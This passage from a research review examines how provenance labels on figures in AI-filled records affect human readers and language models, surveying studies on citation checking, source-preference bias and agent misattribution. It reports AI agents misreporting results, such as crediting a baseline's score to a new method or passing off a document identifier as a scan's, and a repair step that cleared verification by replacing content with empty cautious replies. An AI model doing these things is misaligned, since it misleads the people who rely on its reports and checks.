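The first version of the scoring software put Claude's binding rate at 70.8%. The researchers examined 224 of the failures and found that software errors had caused 172 of them. For example, the software misread dates written in ordinary prose and counted refusals as missing numbers. After the researchers fixed 18 kinds of error, the rate rose to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. In a new sample of 78 failures, software errors had caused only two.

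A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the filings. When the results were weighted to represent all the scored claims, about 20% of the claims that had failed the binding check were correct, and about 5% of those that had passed were wrong. The value check was much worse at identifying errors, as the analyst accepted 26 of the 31 numbers that had failed it. The binding check was too lenient on group totals, where the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 claims that had passed. The analyst had already seen labels from two language models, which may have influenced some of these judgements.

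These error rates suggest what would happen if a shared record automatically refused every figure that failed the binding check. Out of 1,000 figures like those in the benchmark, about 120 would be wrong. The check would block about 75 of these and miss about 45, and it would also block about 19 sound figures. 80% of its rejections would be correct, so the rule would be worthwhile unless blocking a sound figure did more than four times as much harm as admitting a wrong one.

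The original software would have been far less suitable, because only 23% of the failures in the researchers' sample were real. Using its verdicts to block figures would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong entry did at least 3.3 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. The two versions produce the same kind of verdict, so an organisation would have to check a sample of rejections by hand to find out how often they were correct.

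A working record would also lack the benchmark's main advantage, a prepared set of correct bindings. The researchers derived these bindings from 216 written rules, 194 of which were their own design choices. The health authority would have to make similar choices about boundaries, dates and who counts as a resident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future software could establish bindings from filing rules and the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their accounts, but they haven't tested this.

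Clear tags may not stop an agent from filling a cell with the wrong value when the right one is missing. In an experiment in *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), users asked for a scan's identifier, but the tool returned only a document's identifier and a link to an archive. Even when the output clearly marked the identifier as belonging to a document, only 7 of 120 answers reported that there was no scan identifier. Most of the others presented the document's identifier as the scan's. Clear wording worked much better against other mistakes, such as presenting a partial count as complete.

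### True facts credited to the wrong tool

An agent that uses several tools can also get a fact right but name the wrong source for it. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this error in medical agents connected to their tools through the Model Context Protocol. One example is the claim that, according to a patient's chart, the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. The finding comes from a clinical trial and does not appear in the chart. A checker that pools all the tools' outputs would find support for the claim and accept it.

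Their software splits an answer into separate claims and finds the tool output that most resembles each one. It then tests whether that output supports the claim and, separately, whether it came from the source named in the answer. It chose the right output for 86% of 260 claims, but it never had more than two to choose from. On a harder set with many similar sources, it chose correctly for 50% of the claims, and identified both the source and its relation to the claim, such as support or contradiction, for only 23%. These figures fell to 39% and 13% when the alternatives included outputs on the same topic from the wrong patient or chart. Records for two towns with the same name could cause similar errors.

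The software caught all 50 errors that the researchers planted, but each was an obvious swap between a patient's records and the medical literature. None of the recorded sessions mixed the two kinds of source, so how often agents make this mistake unprompted is unknown.

Strict enforcement had drawbacks here too. In a test on 361 claims, the software blocked 138 of the 139 bad ones, but also 67 of the 222 good ones. Of 281 complete answers, it blocked 173. An automatic repair step got all 173 through a second check, but in 144 cases it did so by replacing the remaining unverified content with a cautious reply that made no factual claim. A towns table checked this strictly would have many empty cells, though few of its figures would be falsely attributed.

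### Numbers in papers by AI research agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results as scientific papers. On a benchmark of 135 such papers, an AI judge passed only 21 for research integrity. Commentators often call such failures fabrication. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that was accurate by tracing individual numbers to the agents' files.

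The researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were reported results and the rest mostly settings. The files didn't support 53 of the results. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files. Misattributed values made up 81% of the unsupported results after the researchers weighted the figures to account for how they chose the sample. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but in the files it was the number of seconds a step had taken. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

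Searching the files for a reported value was almost useless as a check because it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. It then changes the number's final digits to create up to ten decoys, and certifies the number only if its match is good enough and better than any decoy's. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a results file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected a reported result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, because the best match was a configuration setting.

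The program certified 85 numbers, 78 of which were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, and deleting every uncertified number would remove more good figures than bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among claims that the researchers had kept out of tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the program approve what it can and using a model to sort the rest for human review.

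Logging the query behind each number may reduce these mix-ups, though copying errors remain. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that writes research reports from databases and cites the query behind each figure. One of its developers checked 50 numerical claims. The query answered the right question in 94% of cases and was never clearly wrong, but 10% of the numbers didn't match the table the query returned. The sample is small, and the checker wasn't independent.

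Even a low error rate for individual figures can leave a mistake in many reports. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos by four AI agents against official company documents. The documents contradicted 1.2–1.8% of the claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Most of these errors were wrong numbers.

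If each of the *n* claims in a memo has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that the memo contains an error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. DeepSeek's memos had about 48 claims each and an error rate of 1.17%, so the formula predicts that 43% of them contain an error, close to the observed 40%. For memos by OpenAI's Codex, with 63 claims each and an error rate of 1.77%, it predicts 68%, but only 37% contained an error. Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos, averaging three per affected memo, so a reader who finds one wrong figure in a Codex memo has good reason to check the others.

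## Experiments on human readers

To test directly whether readers act on a label, an experimenter could show planners the same figure, such as 48,210, marked "retrieved", "cited" or "recalled", and record how many look it up. A search of recent preprints found no such experiment. The nearest evidence comes from studies of citations, links to source data, "AI-generated" notices and notes about confidence.

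Some of these studies ask people how much they trust an answer, some record whether people open the source, and some count how often people end up with the right answer. The health authority cares most about the last measure.

### Readers trust citations more often than they open them

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Among those shown citations, some people got links to relevant web pages, and others got links that the software picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

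Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The paper offers only weak evidence for the claim in its abstract that even random citations raised trust. Estimated trust was only about 0.13 points higher for answers with random citations than for answers with none, and the paper doesn't test that difference directly. The analysis also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the uncertainty is larger than the paper reports.

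Participants checked the citations, by hovering over them, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (10%). People who checked tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. Those who checked a random citation trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before. A planner who finds that one population figure labelled "cited" links to an irrelevant page might likewise go on trusting the agent's other citations.

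Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also measured whether people's final answers were correct. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no questions, along with a fictional AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the model's.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
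|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources helped people whether the model was right or wrong, whereas explanations made them agree with it more in both cases. Even with sources, more than two-thirds of people accepted the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

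Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source got the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may explain only part of this gap. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but an agent's citations may not be.

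One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The model wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, and with 83% when it was consistent. This is a reason to show a computed value's inputs beside it, since readers can then spot some errors without opening anything.

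Users of commercial chatbots also seem to check few references. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users were the most engaged, and they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

People's checks are sometimes shallow. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer, and some were satisfied with one source that agreed.

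### Links from an entry to its source

A link to the exact cell or passage should make checking easier. In the SymGen user study, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether summaries of basketball games matched a table of statistics. The researchers created errors by replacing a number with a real value from another cell, no more than two units away. These errors resemble the binding errors in the audits of company filings. Each person checked two summaries with links and two without.

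With the links, participants took less time, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at identifying the summaries with errors. They earned a bonus for correct answers, which gave them a reason to check, and a busy planner may not have that reason.

Links did improve accuracy in *Traceable Text* (2024), which tested them on summaries of patients' medical records. Readers with links answered questions faster and got markedly more answers right when the summary contained hallucinations. Links may have helped more here because a patient's notes are harder to search than a table of statistics. If so, a link to page 14 of a long council PDF would help planners more than a link to a short database reply.

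The study whose setup most resembles a shared table is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Its 162 participants were given three tables, each with five entries that an AI model had filled in from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the entry.

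| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Trust in the AI's entries (1–7) | Entries accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 4.1 | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 4.3 | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 5.4 | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. If people accept a share *h* of the correct entries and catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, their accuracy is 0.7*h* + 0.3*d* and their acceptance rate is 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*). Subtracting the second from the first gives *d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), because the people who saw explanations also rejected very few correct entries. They were about as confident in their own judgements as everyone else. A manager could not have told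 from their accuracy or confidence that they were missing more than half of the errors.

The researchers told readers that a different AI would check each entry and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the model that produced the entries to justify each one. It only sometimes objected to the wrong ones. The result therefore shows how much harm an undeserved "checked" label can do.

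The harm may be smaller for a population figure, however. The gap in accuracy came from lists and summaries, and what people could consult made no significant difference for short entries such as a study's location. The experiment also can't show how often people check, because the researchers excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting material.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to improve two AI-written drafts about Mars missions with the help of a chatbot. For one draft, the chatbot's answers linked to sentences in the source papers. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split each answer into claims, matched them to claims in the papers and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

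The researchers trusted the chatbot less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22), but they edited the drafts about as much with either interface. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the similarity between the original and edited drafts was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. Clicks on the source information rose from 8.3 to 12.5 per person with PaperTrail, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance.

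This is good evidence that trust can fall without an obvious change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the drafts became more accurate, because the measure counts changed words. A researcher who checked every claim and found them all correct would score the same as one who checked nothing. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and its answers to new questions took about 90 seconds, so participants may have had little time left for editing.

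### "AI-generated" notices on whole texts

Labelling a text as AI-written seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were almost equally persuasive with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

Such notices can still make a text seem less accurate. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which AI labels reduced the perceived accuracy of news headlines, including true and human-written ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect in a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article with the label, but found only limited effects beyond that. These results are compatible with the finding on persuasion,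 since a reader can consider an article slightly less accurate and still accept its argument.

Zhang and colleagues had 81 people rate three short texts about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person saw one text without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a sidebar showing how many of its claims had been verified, such as "5 / 5".

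Without a label, false texts scored 6.28 and true ones 5.78, so people couldn't tell them apart. The scores were 5.04 and 6.70 with the banner, and 3.93 and 8.08 with the sidebar. The sidebar had by far the largest effect, but the researchers had made sure it was always right. Their software for producing such ratings scored 0.54 at detecting hallucinations in 200 real AI answers, where 0.5 is guessing. People who rely on the sidebar this much would probably also believe it when it was wrong, though the experiment didn't test that.

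The topics also differed between conditions. For example, the only false text with a sidebar was about matcha, and the only true text without a label was about quantum computing. Part of the effect may therefore come from the texts themselves.

### When only some figures have a label

Warnings on some items can make the others look safer, which Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called the *implied truth effect*. According to the summary in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), this happens because people assume unmarked items have passed a check.

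Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for a similar effect with AI labels on images. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones. Half of the claims in each set were false. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-generated image, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

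People correctly rejected false claims beside AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But in the groups with labels, people were also less likely to believe true claims beside AI-generated images and more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

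Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true from false. The researchers measured this ability as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true claims that a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

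Believing that a set is mixed can also change how people read the labelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed participants Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles.

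The towns table could easily become such a mixture. Suppose 24 of its 300 populations are recalled and the agent marks half of them. The 288 unmarked populations then include 12 recalled ones, or 4.2%, compared with 8% for the whole table. In general, if a share *p* of the figures is recalled and a share *m* of those has the label, the recalled share of the unmarked figures is

*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

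It is therefore reasonable to trust the unmarked figures a little more, but readers may trust them much more than that. If the agent marked only three of the 24 recalled populations, 7.1% of the unmarked ones would still be recalled, but planners would see a few warnings and might assume that the agent had checked the rest. They might assume the same about entries made before the labelling began.

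The World Bank's advice to treat every unmarked number as unverified works only if readers know and remember it. A safer design would label every figure, using "origin unknown" where nobody recorded the source, so that readers wouldn't take a missing label to mean the figure had been checked. This follows from how the effect seems to arise, but researchers would still need to test it on tables of figures.

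### Confidence notes

Some systems add a note about how sure the model is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such notes on 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

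Some screenshots had a "high" or "low" confidence label, some had a percentage (85% or 30%), and others had sources or no note. People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63, so most could hardly tell them apart. The type of note had only a small effect on trust. People trusted answers with labels or sources more than those with percentages, and these differences, the largest reported, were about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of note no longer had a detectable effect, but correctness made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

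The small effects are not strong evidence that readers ignore confidence notes, because these comparisons combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions, and a rise in trust from one could cancel a fall from the other. It's also unsurprising that a note stops mattering when people know the answer, but planners usually have to use a population figure before they learn whether it was right.

The researchers also interviewed eight AI users and found a more basic problem, which was that they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, some the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked. A reader who assumes this could take "high confidence" beside a recalled 48,210 as a sign that the agent had looked the number up.

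A margin of error, as in "48,210 ± 600", shows how precisely the statistics office knows the population, whereas a confidence rating concerns whether the model's answer is right. Warren and colleagues didn't test margins of error, so their results are no reason for an agent to leave one out when the source provides it.

### Why trust, checking and correct use come apart

| Study | People | Stated trust or confidence | Checking | Correct use |
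|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 303 | Higher with citations | 10% of cited answers | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | 308 | More confident with sources | 26% of answers with sources | Fewer wrong answers accepted with sources |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | 60 | Slightly more confident with links | Required, but faster with links | No change |
| Irons and colleagues | 162 | Highest with AI explanations | Required | Fewest errors caught with AI explanations |
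| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 | Lower with detailed links | No clear change | Not measured, similar amount of editing |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 | Not compared here | Not measured | Slightly worse with labels |
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 | Small differences between notes | Not measured | Not measured |

A label can change how much readers say they trust a figure without changing how often they check it, because giving a rating takes no effort and checking takes time. People also overestimate how much they check, or at least overstate it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, which could mean opening only one source in ten.

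If readers check a share *c* of the wrong figures, and each check exposes the error with probability *s*, a share 1 − *cs* of the wrong figures will go undetected. With the 10% checking rate from Ding and colleagues and the 81% detection rate of the best group in the study by Irons and colleagues, about 92% of the errors would go undetected. Doubling the checking rate would reduce this to 84%. A link that only makes each check faster would not change this share unless readers used the time they saved to check more figures.

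Labels could also direct the checks that people already make. Suppose the planners have time to look up 30 of the 300 populations. Choosing at random, they would check two or three of the 24 recalled ones on average. With accurate labels, they could check all 24 and still have time for six others. This may be the best argument for labelling individual figures, but these experiments didn't measure whether labels change which entries people check.

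### How far the results apply to single figures

A "recalled" label marks a specific value and implies that the reader should do something about it, whereas a "Made with AI" banner does neither. The weak effect of AI notices on persuasion is therefore poor evidence that planners would ignore the label.

The strong effect of the "claims verified" sidebar is equally poor evidence that a "retrieved" label would help. The sidebar indicated that a text was true, which a "retrieved" label does not. Readers may miss this distinction, as they did with the labels on images, and accept a population figure that was retrieved for the wrong district.

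The low rates of checking probably apply more widely, because opening a source takes effort whether it supports a paragraph or a number. But the rates depend on the setting. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked on questions while thinking aloud, and they opened sources more often than people in the online experiment (64% compared with 26%). The 16 used a different chatbot and could ask it further questions, so being observed may not be the only reason for the difference. Planners who have to defend their choice of clinic might also check more than paid volunteers answering trivia questions.

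In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could give planners identical tables, vary only the labels, and record which figures the planners look up and where they would put the clinic. Some of the figures and labels would have to be wrong, to show what happens when readers rely on them. If 10% of planners look up a particular figure when it has no label, a study would need about 200 planners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20%.

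## Experiments on single models that read labelled information

AI agents read shared records too. An agent drafting the clinic plan may find 48,210 labelled "recalled" in one place and 51,900 labelled "retrieved" in another. It could ignore the labels, accept the figure with the stronger label regardless of content, or weigh the labels alongside other evidence, such as the number of households.

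Researchers usually test whether a model uses source labels by giving it two conflicting, equally plausible claims and changing only the stated source. If the answers stay the same, the model is ignoring the label. If they change, the model may be following the label automatically or weighing it as evidence. To tell which, researchers have to vary something else, such as the source's stated accuracy or whether the labelled claim makes sense.

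### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) applied this design in *Whose Facts Win?* to 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each question came with two tables about an invented person, building or event, and the tables differed in one value. For example, one gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Each table named an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual as its source, so nothing in a model's training could favour either value or either source.

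The researchers measured how far the sources moved the model's answer:

preference = *P*(A with sources shown) − *P*(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% without sources and 60% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a newspaper. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. The researchers averaged the results over 7,440 pairs and both orders of the tables. They used both orders because many models tended to choose the first or second table regardless of its content.

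All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The size of the preference depended heavily on which sources were compared. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured government over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4 points.

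The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same numbers as article IDs, so the models were responding to what the number meant, not just its size.

These results show that the models didn't ignore the labels. They don't show whether the models simply followed the labels or weighed them against other evidence, because the label was the only reason to choose one answer over the other. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%, even with sources shown.

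Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models with real source names and found that the models' preferences depended on the topic. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, but only 19% for computer vision. They therefore seem to have weighed the source against the topic rather than followed the label blindly. But GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was labelled with its name and 53% when it was labelled with its social media handle. A health authority that writes "retrieved" in one table and "DB query" in another might likewise get different behaviour from its agents. Telling the models to disregard their source preferences had little effect.

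### Two copies outweigh a better source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two identical tables from social media. Every model now favoured social media, with an average shift of 33.9 points when the two copies named different users and 30.0 points when they named the same one. When the researchers instead put both usernames above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government table.

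A model that weighed the evidence properly would do roughly the reverse. It would give more weight to agreement from a second user, who may be an independent witness, than to a second copy of the same user's table, which adds no evidence. In the health authority's files, a model swayed by copies could trust a recalled figure of 48,210 that someone has pasted into a briefing and a wiki over a retrieved figure of 51,900 that appears only once.

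Instructing the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma-3-4B from 45.9 to 9.6 points when the government's table competed with repeated, unattributed information, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the table. Removing duplicates before the agent reads them would also work in this simple setting, but real documents rarely repeat a figure in identical text.

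### Telling a model to disregard a source

A label such as "recalled" may come with an instruction not to rely on the figure. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models obey such instructions. They generated documents in the style of sources such as Encyclopedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction website, and labelled each with its supposed web address. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The least trustworthy documents had an unknown source. The prompts told the models to discard untrustworthy sources.

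The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable document gives a different answer. In the third, the model summarises a reliable and an unreliable document and should leave out what only the unreliable one claims. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document's source was unknown and the reliable document, if there was one, came from Britannica.

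| Model | Unknown source only | Unknown source contradicts Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica when it conflicted with the unknown source, but it never declined to answer when the unknown source was all it had. The label's failure to stop it from answering is a problem for the towns table, where a recalled population will often be the only one in the cell.

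The models could identify the better sources when asked, but didn't always apply that judgement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a fan fiction story wasn't a factual source, but then mentioned in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in that story.

The test doesn't isolate the label, because the documents from unknown sources were also rambling and conspiratorial. On pairs of real news articles, which differ less in style, GPT-4o's error rate rose to 28.8%, from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. This suggests that style partly explained the lower error rate on the synthetic documents. Gemini's rate rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but it rarely gave the wrong value. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, which the test counts as an error.

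All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A search of recent preprints found no scores for current models, so the error rates reported here are poor estimates for agents in use now.

### "My calculator showed" and "I believe"

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports the closest test of a looked-up number against one that is merely believed. Kawada and Kellis gave arithmetic problems to nine open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Each problem came with a wrong answer, either as the output of a tool or in a message from the user. For example, 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, came with the answer 137.

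All nine models adopted wrong answers more often from the tool. Models also accepted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap in acceptance of 0.176. The name of the tool made little difference.

Kawada and Kellis also measured how much of its initial view a model kept. In simplified form, their equation is

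log(final odds) = *w* × log(initial odds) + *t*

where the odds compare the suggested answer with another one, *w* is the weight on the model's initial odds, and *t* is the push from the message. The three reactions give different values:

- A model that ignores the message has *w* = 1 and *t* = 0.
- A model that follows it whatever the content has *w* = 0 and a large *t*.
- A model that uses it as evidence in the standard Bayesian way has *w* = 1. Its *t* depends on how reliable the source is and how likely the source would be to make that particular mistake.

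The measured weights were 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's message and 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool's output, and every model had a lower weight for the tool's output. Llama-3.3-70B had weights of 0.85 and 0.44. If it initially gave 127 nine times the probability of 137, that ratio would fall to about 6.5 to 1 after a user's message and 2.6 to 1 after a tool's output, even before adding *t*. The small model Gemma-4-E4B had a weight of 0.00 for a tool's output, so it would keep none of its initial preference for one number over the other.

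The models therefore fell between weighing and following, and were closer to following when the number came from a tool. Following can help when the model's own first guess is poor. But in cases where models would otherwise have been right 76% of the time, a wrong answer close to the true one reduced their accuracy to 22%.

The effect depends on the source stated for a number, and anyone who controls the text can change that statement, so a false "retrieved" label could influence a model as much as a true one. An agent's ability to spot errors may often not stop it from adopting them. On logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers they had rejected when asked only to check them.

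Another way to test whether a model weighs its sources is to vary a source's stated track record. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this with a sentence giving the percentage of earlier questions the source got right. A related experiment in the paper attributed the same false claim to different sources, and apparently credible external sources influenced models far more often than the user's own belief did.

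Weighing would produce that pattern, but so would responding to signs of credibility without checking the content. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing claims with impossible content. Adding a valid method and statistics to one source's claim turned that source from the weakest of four into the dominant one, and adding impossible statistics had nearly the same effect. The six models criticised every claim they reviewed on its own, including the valid ones. An agent might similarly favour "48,210 ± 600" for its precision even if the margin of error makes no sense.

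### Passages from memory beside passages from search

Earlier models had a strong bias towards model-written text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 two passages, one it had generated and one retrieved from Wikipedia, only one of which led to the right answer. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when its own passage was right, but only 18% when the retrieved one was. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed a similar bias.

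The models favoured the generated passages mainly because these matched the wording of the question more closely and the retrieved ones were often fragments of longer articles. Agreement with the model's memory mattered less. A bare number in a table has neither advantage, so this bias may not apply to the town's population figure. The models tested are also several generations old.

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to make better use of recalled and retrieved text by labelling each. Their method has a model write a passage from memory and adds it to ten passages from a web search. It labels each passage "own memory" or "external retrieval", then has the model group the passages that agree and choose the most reliable answer. The researchers also ran the method without the labels.

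| Dataset | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy without labels | Difference in points | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.2% | 48.1% | +2.1 | +6 |
| TriviaQA | 81.6% | 82.3% | −0.7 | −2 |
| BioASQ | 58.0% | 57.7% | +0.3 | +1 |
| PopQA | 40.5% | 39.9% | +0.6 | +1 |
| All 1,042 questions | 59.2% | 58.6% | +0.6 | +6 |

The last column converts the published percentages into whole questions. A net gain of six questions in 1,042 is too small to show that the labels helped. In another test, merely changing the order of the passages moved the method's accuracy by up to 0.6 points. According to the paper, this analysis used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the accuracy with labels matches the paper's main results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For Gemini, the full method beat ordinary search by 5.5 points, so most of the improvement must have come from steps other than labelling.

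The labels may have been of little use on these questions. When Claude's memory and the search results led to different answers and one was right, memory was right 47% of the time and search 53%, so knowing which answer came from which source would barely improve on choosing at random. The label should be more useful for a small town's population, which models recall poorly. Huang (2026) concludes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of ways to reduce hallucinations, that the mixed results leave it unclear when a model can use such labels to identify the authoritative passage.

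### Labels closest to "recalled by a model"

The label closest to "recalled" in these experiments is "own memory", but it marked the model's own recollection, not an entry by another agent. The researchers also removed the labels instead of swapping them, and measured accuracy instead of how much weight the model gave each passage. A search of recent preprints found no experiment that gives a model the same figure labelled "retrieved" in one case and "recalled by a model" in another.

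Some experiments label a claim as coming from an AI. When Schuster and colleagues attributed the conflicting tables to "User" and "AI Assistant", smaller models generally chose the assistant's value and larger ones the user's, but the Gemma models always chose the user's. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that claims attributed to human experts influenced models more than claims attributed to other language models. Its sources were right or wrong at random, so the result shows that the models responded to the source's name, not that they had learned how reliable the source was.

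Models also seem to rate creative writing lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models comparing literary passages chose the AI-written one only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct. The bias was similar with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". But results on literary passages are a poor guide to how a model would treat a population figure.

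The phrase "No source available" is closer to what an agent should learn from a recalled figure's label. When Schuster and colleagues removed it, leaving those tables with no source line, most models still favoured tables from institutions, but less strongly. They also removed the mention of sources from the instructions, so the missing phrase may not be the only reason the preference weakened. Still, the result supports writing "recalled" beside 48,210 rather than leaving the label blank.

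## Experiments on agent chains and shared memories

A label that influences one model may be lost before the figure reaches the planners. One agent fills in the towns table, a second writes a briefing from it, and a third drafts the clinic plan from the briefing. Researchers have built small versions of such chains, and of memories that a team of agents reads and writes, to track what happens to a doubtful claim. Most of these experiments use short factual statements instead of figures.

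### Five agents in a row

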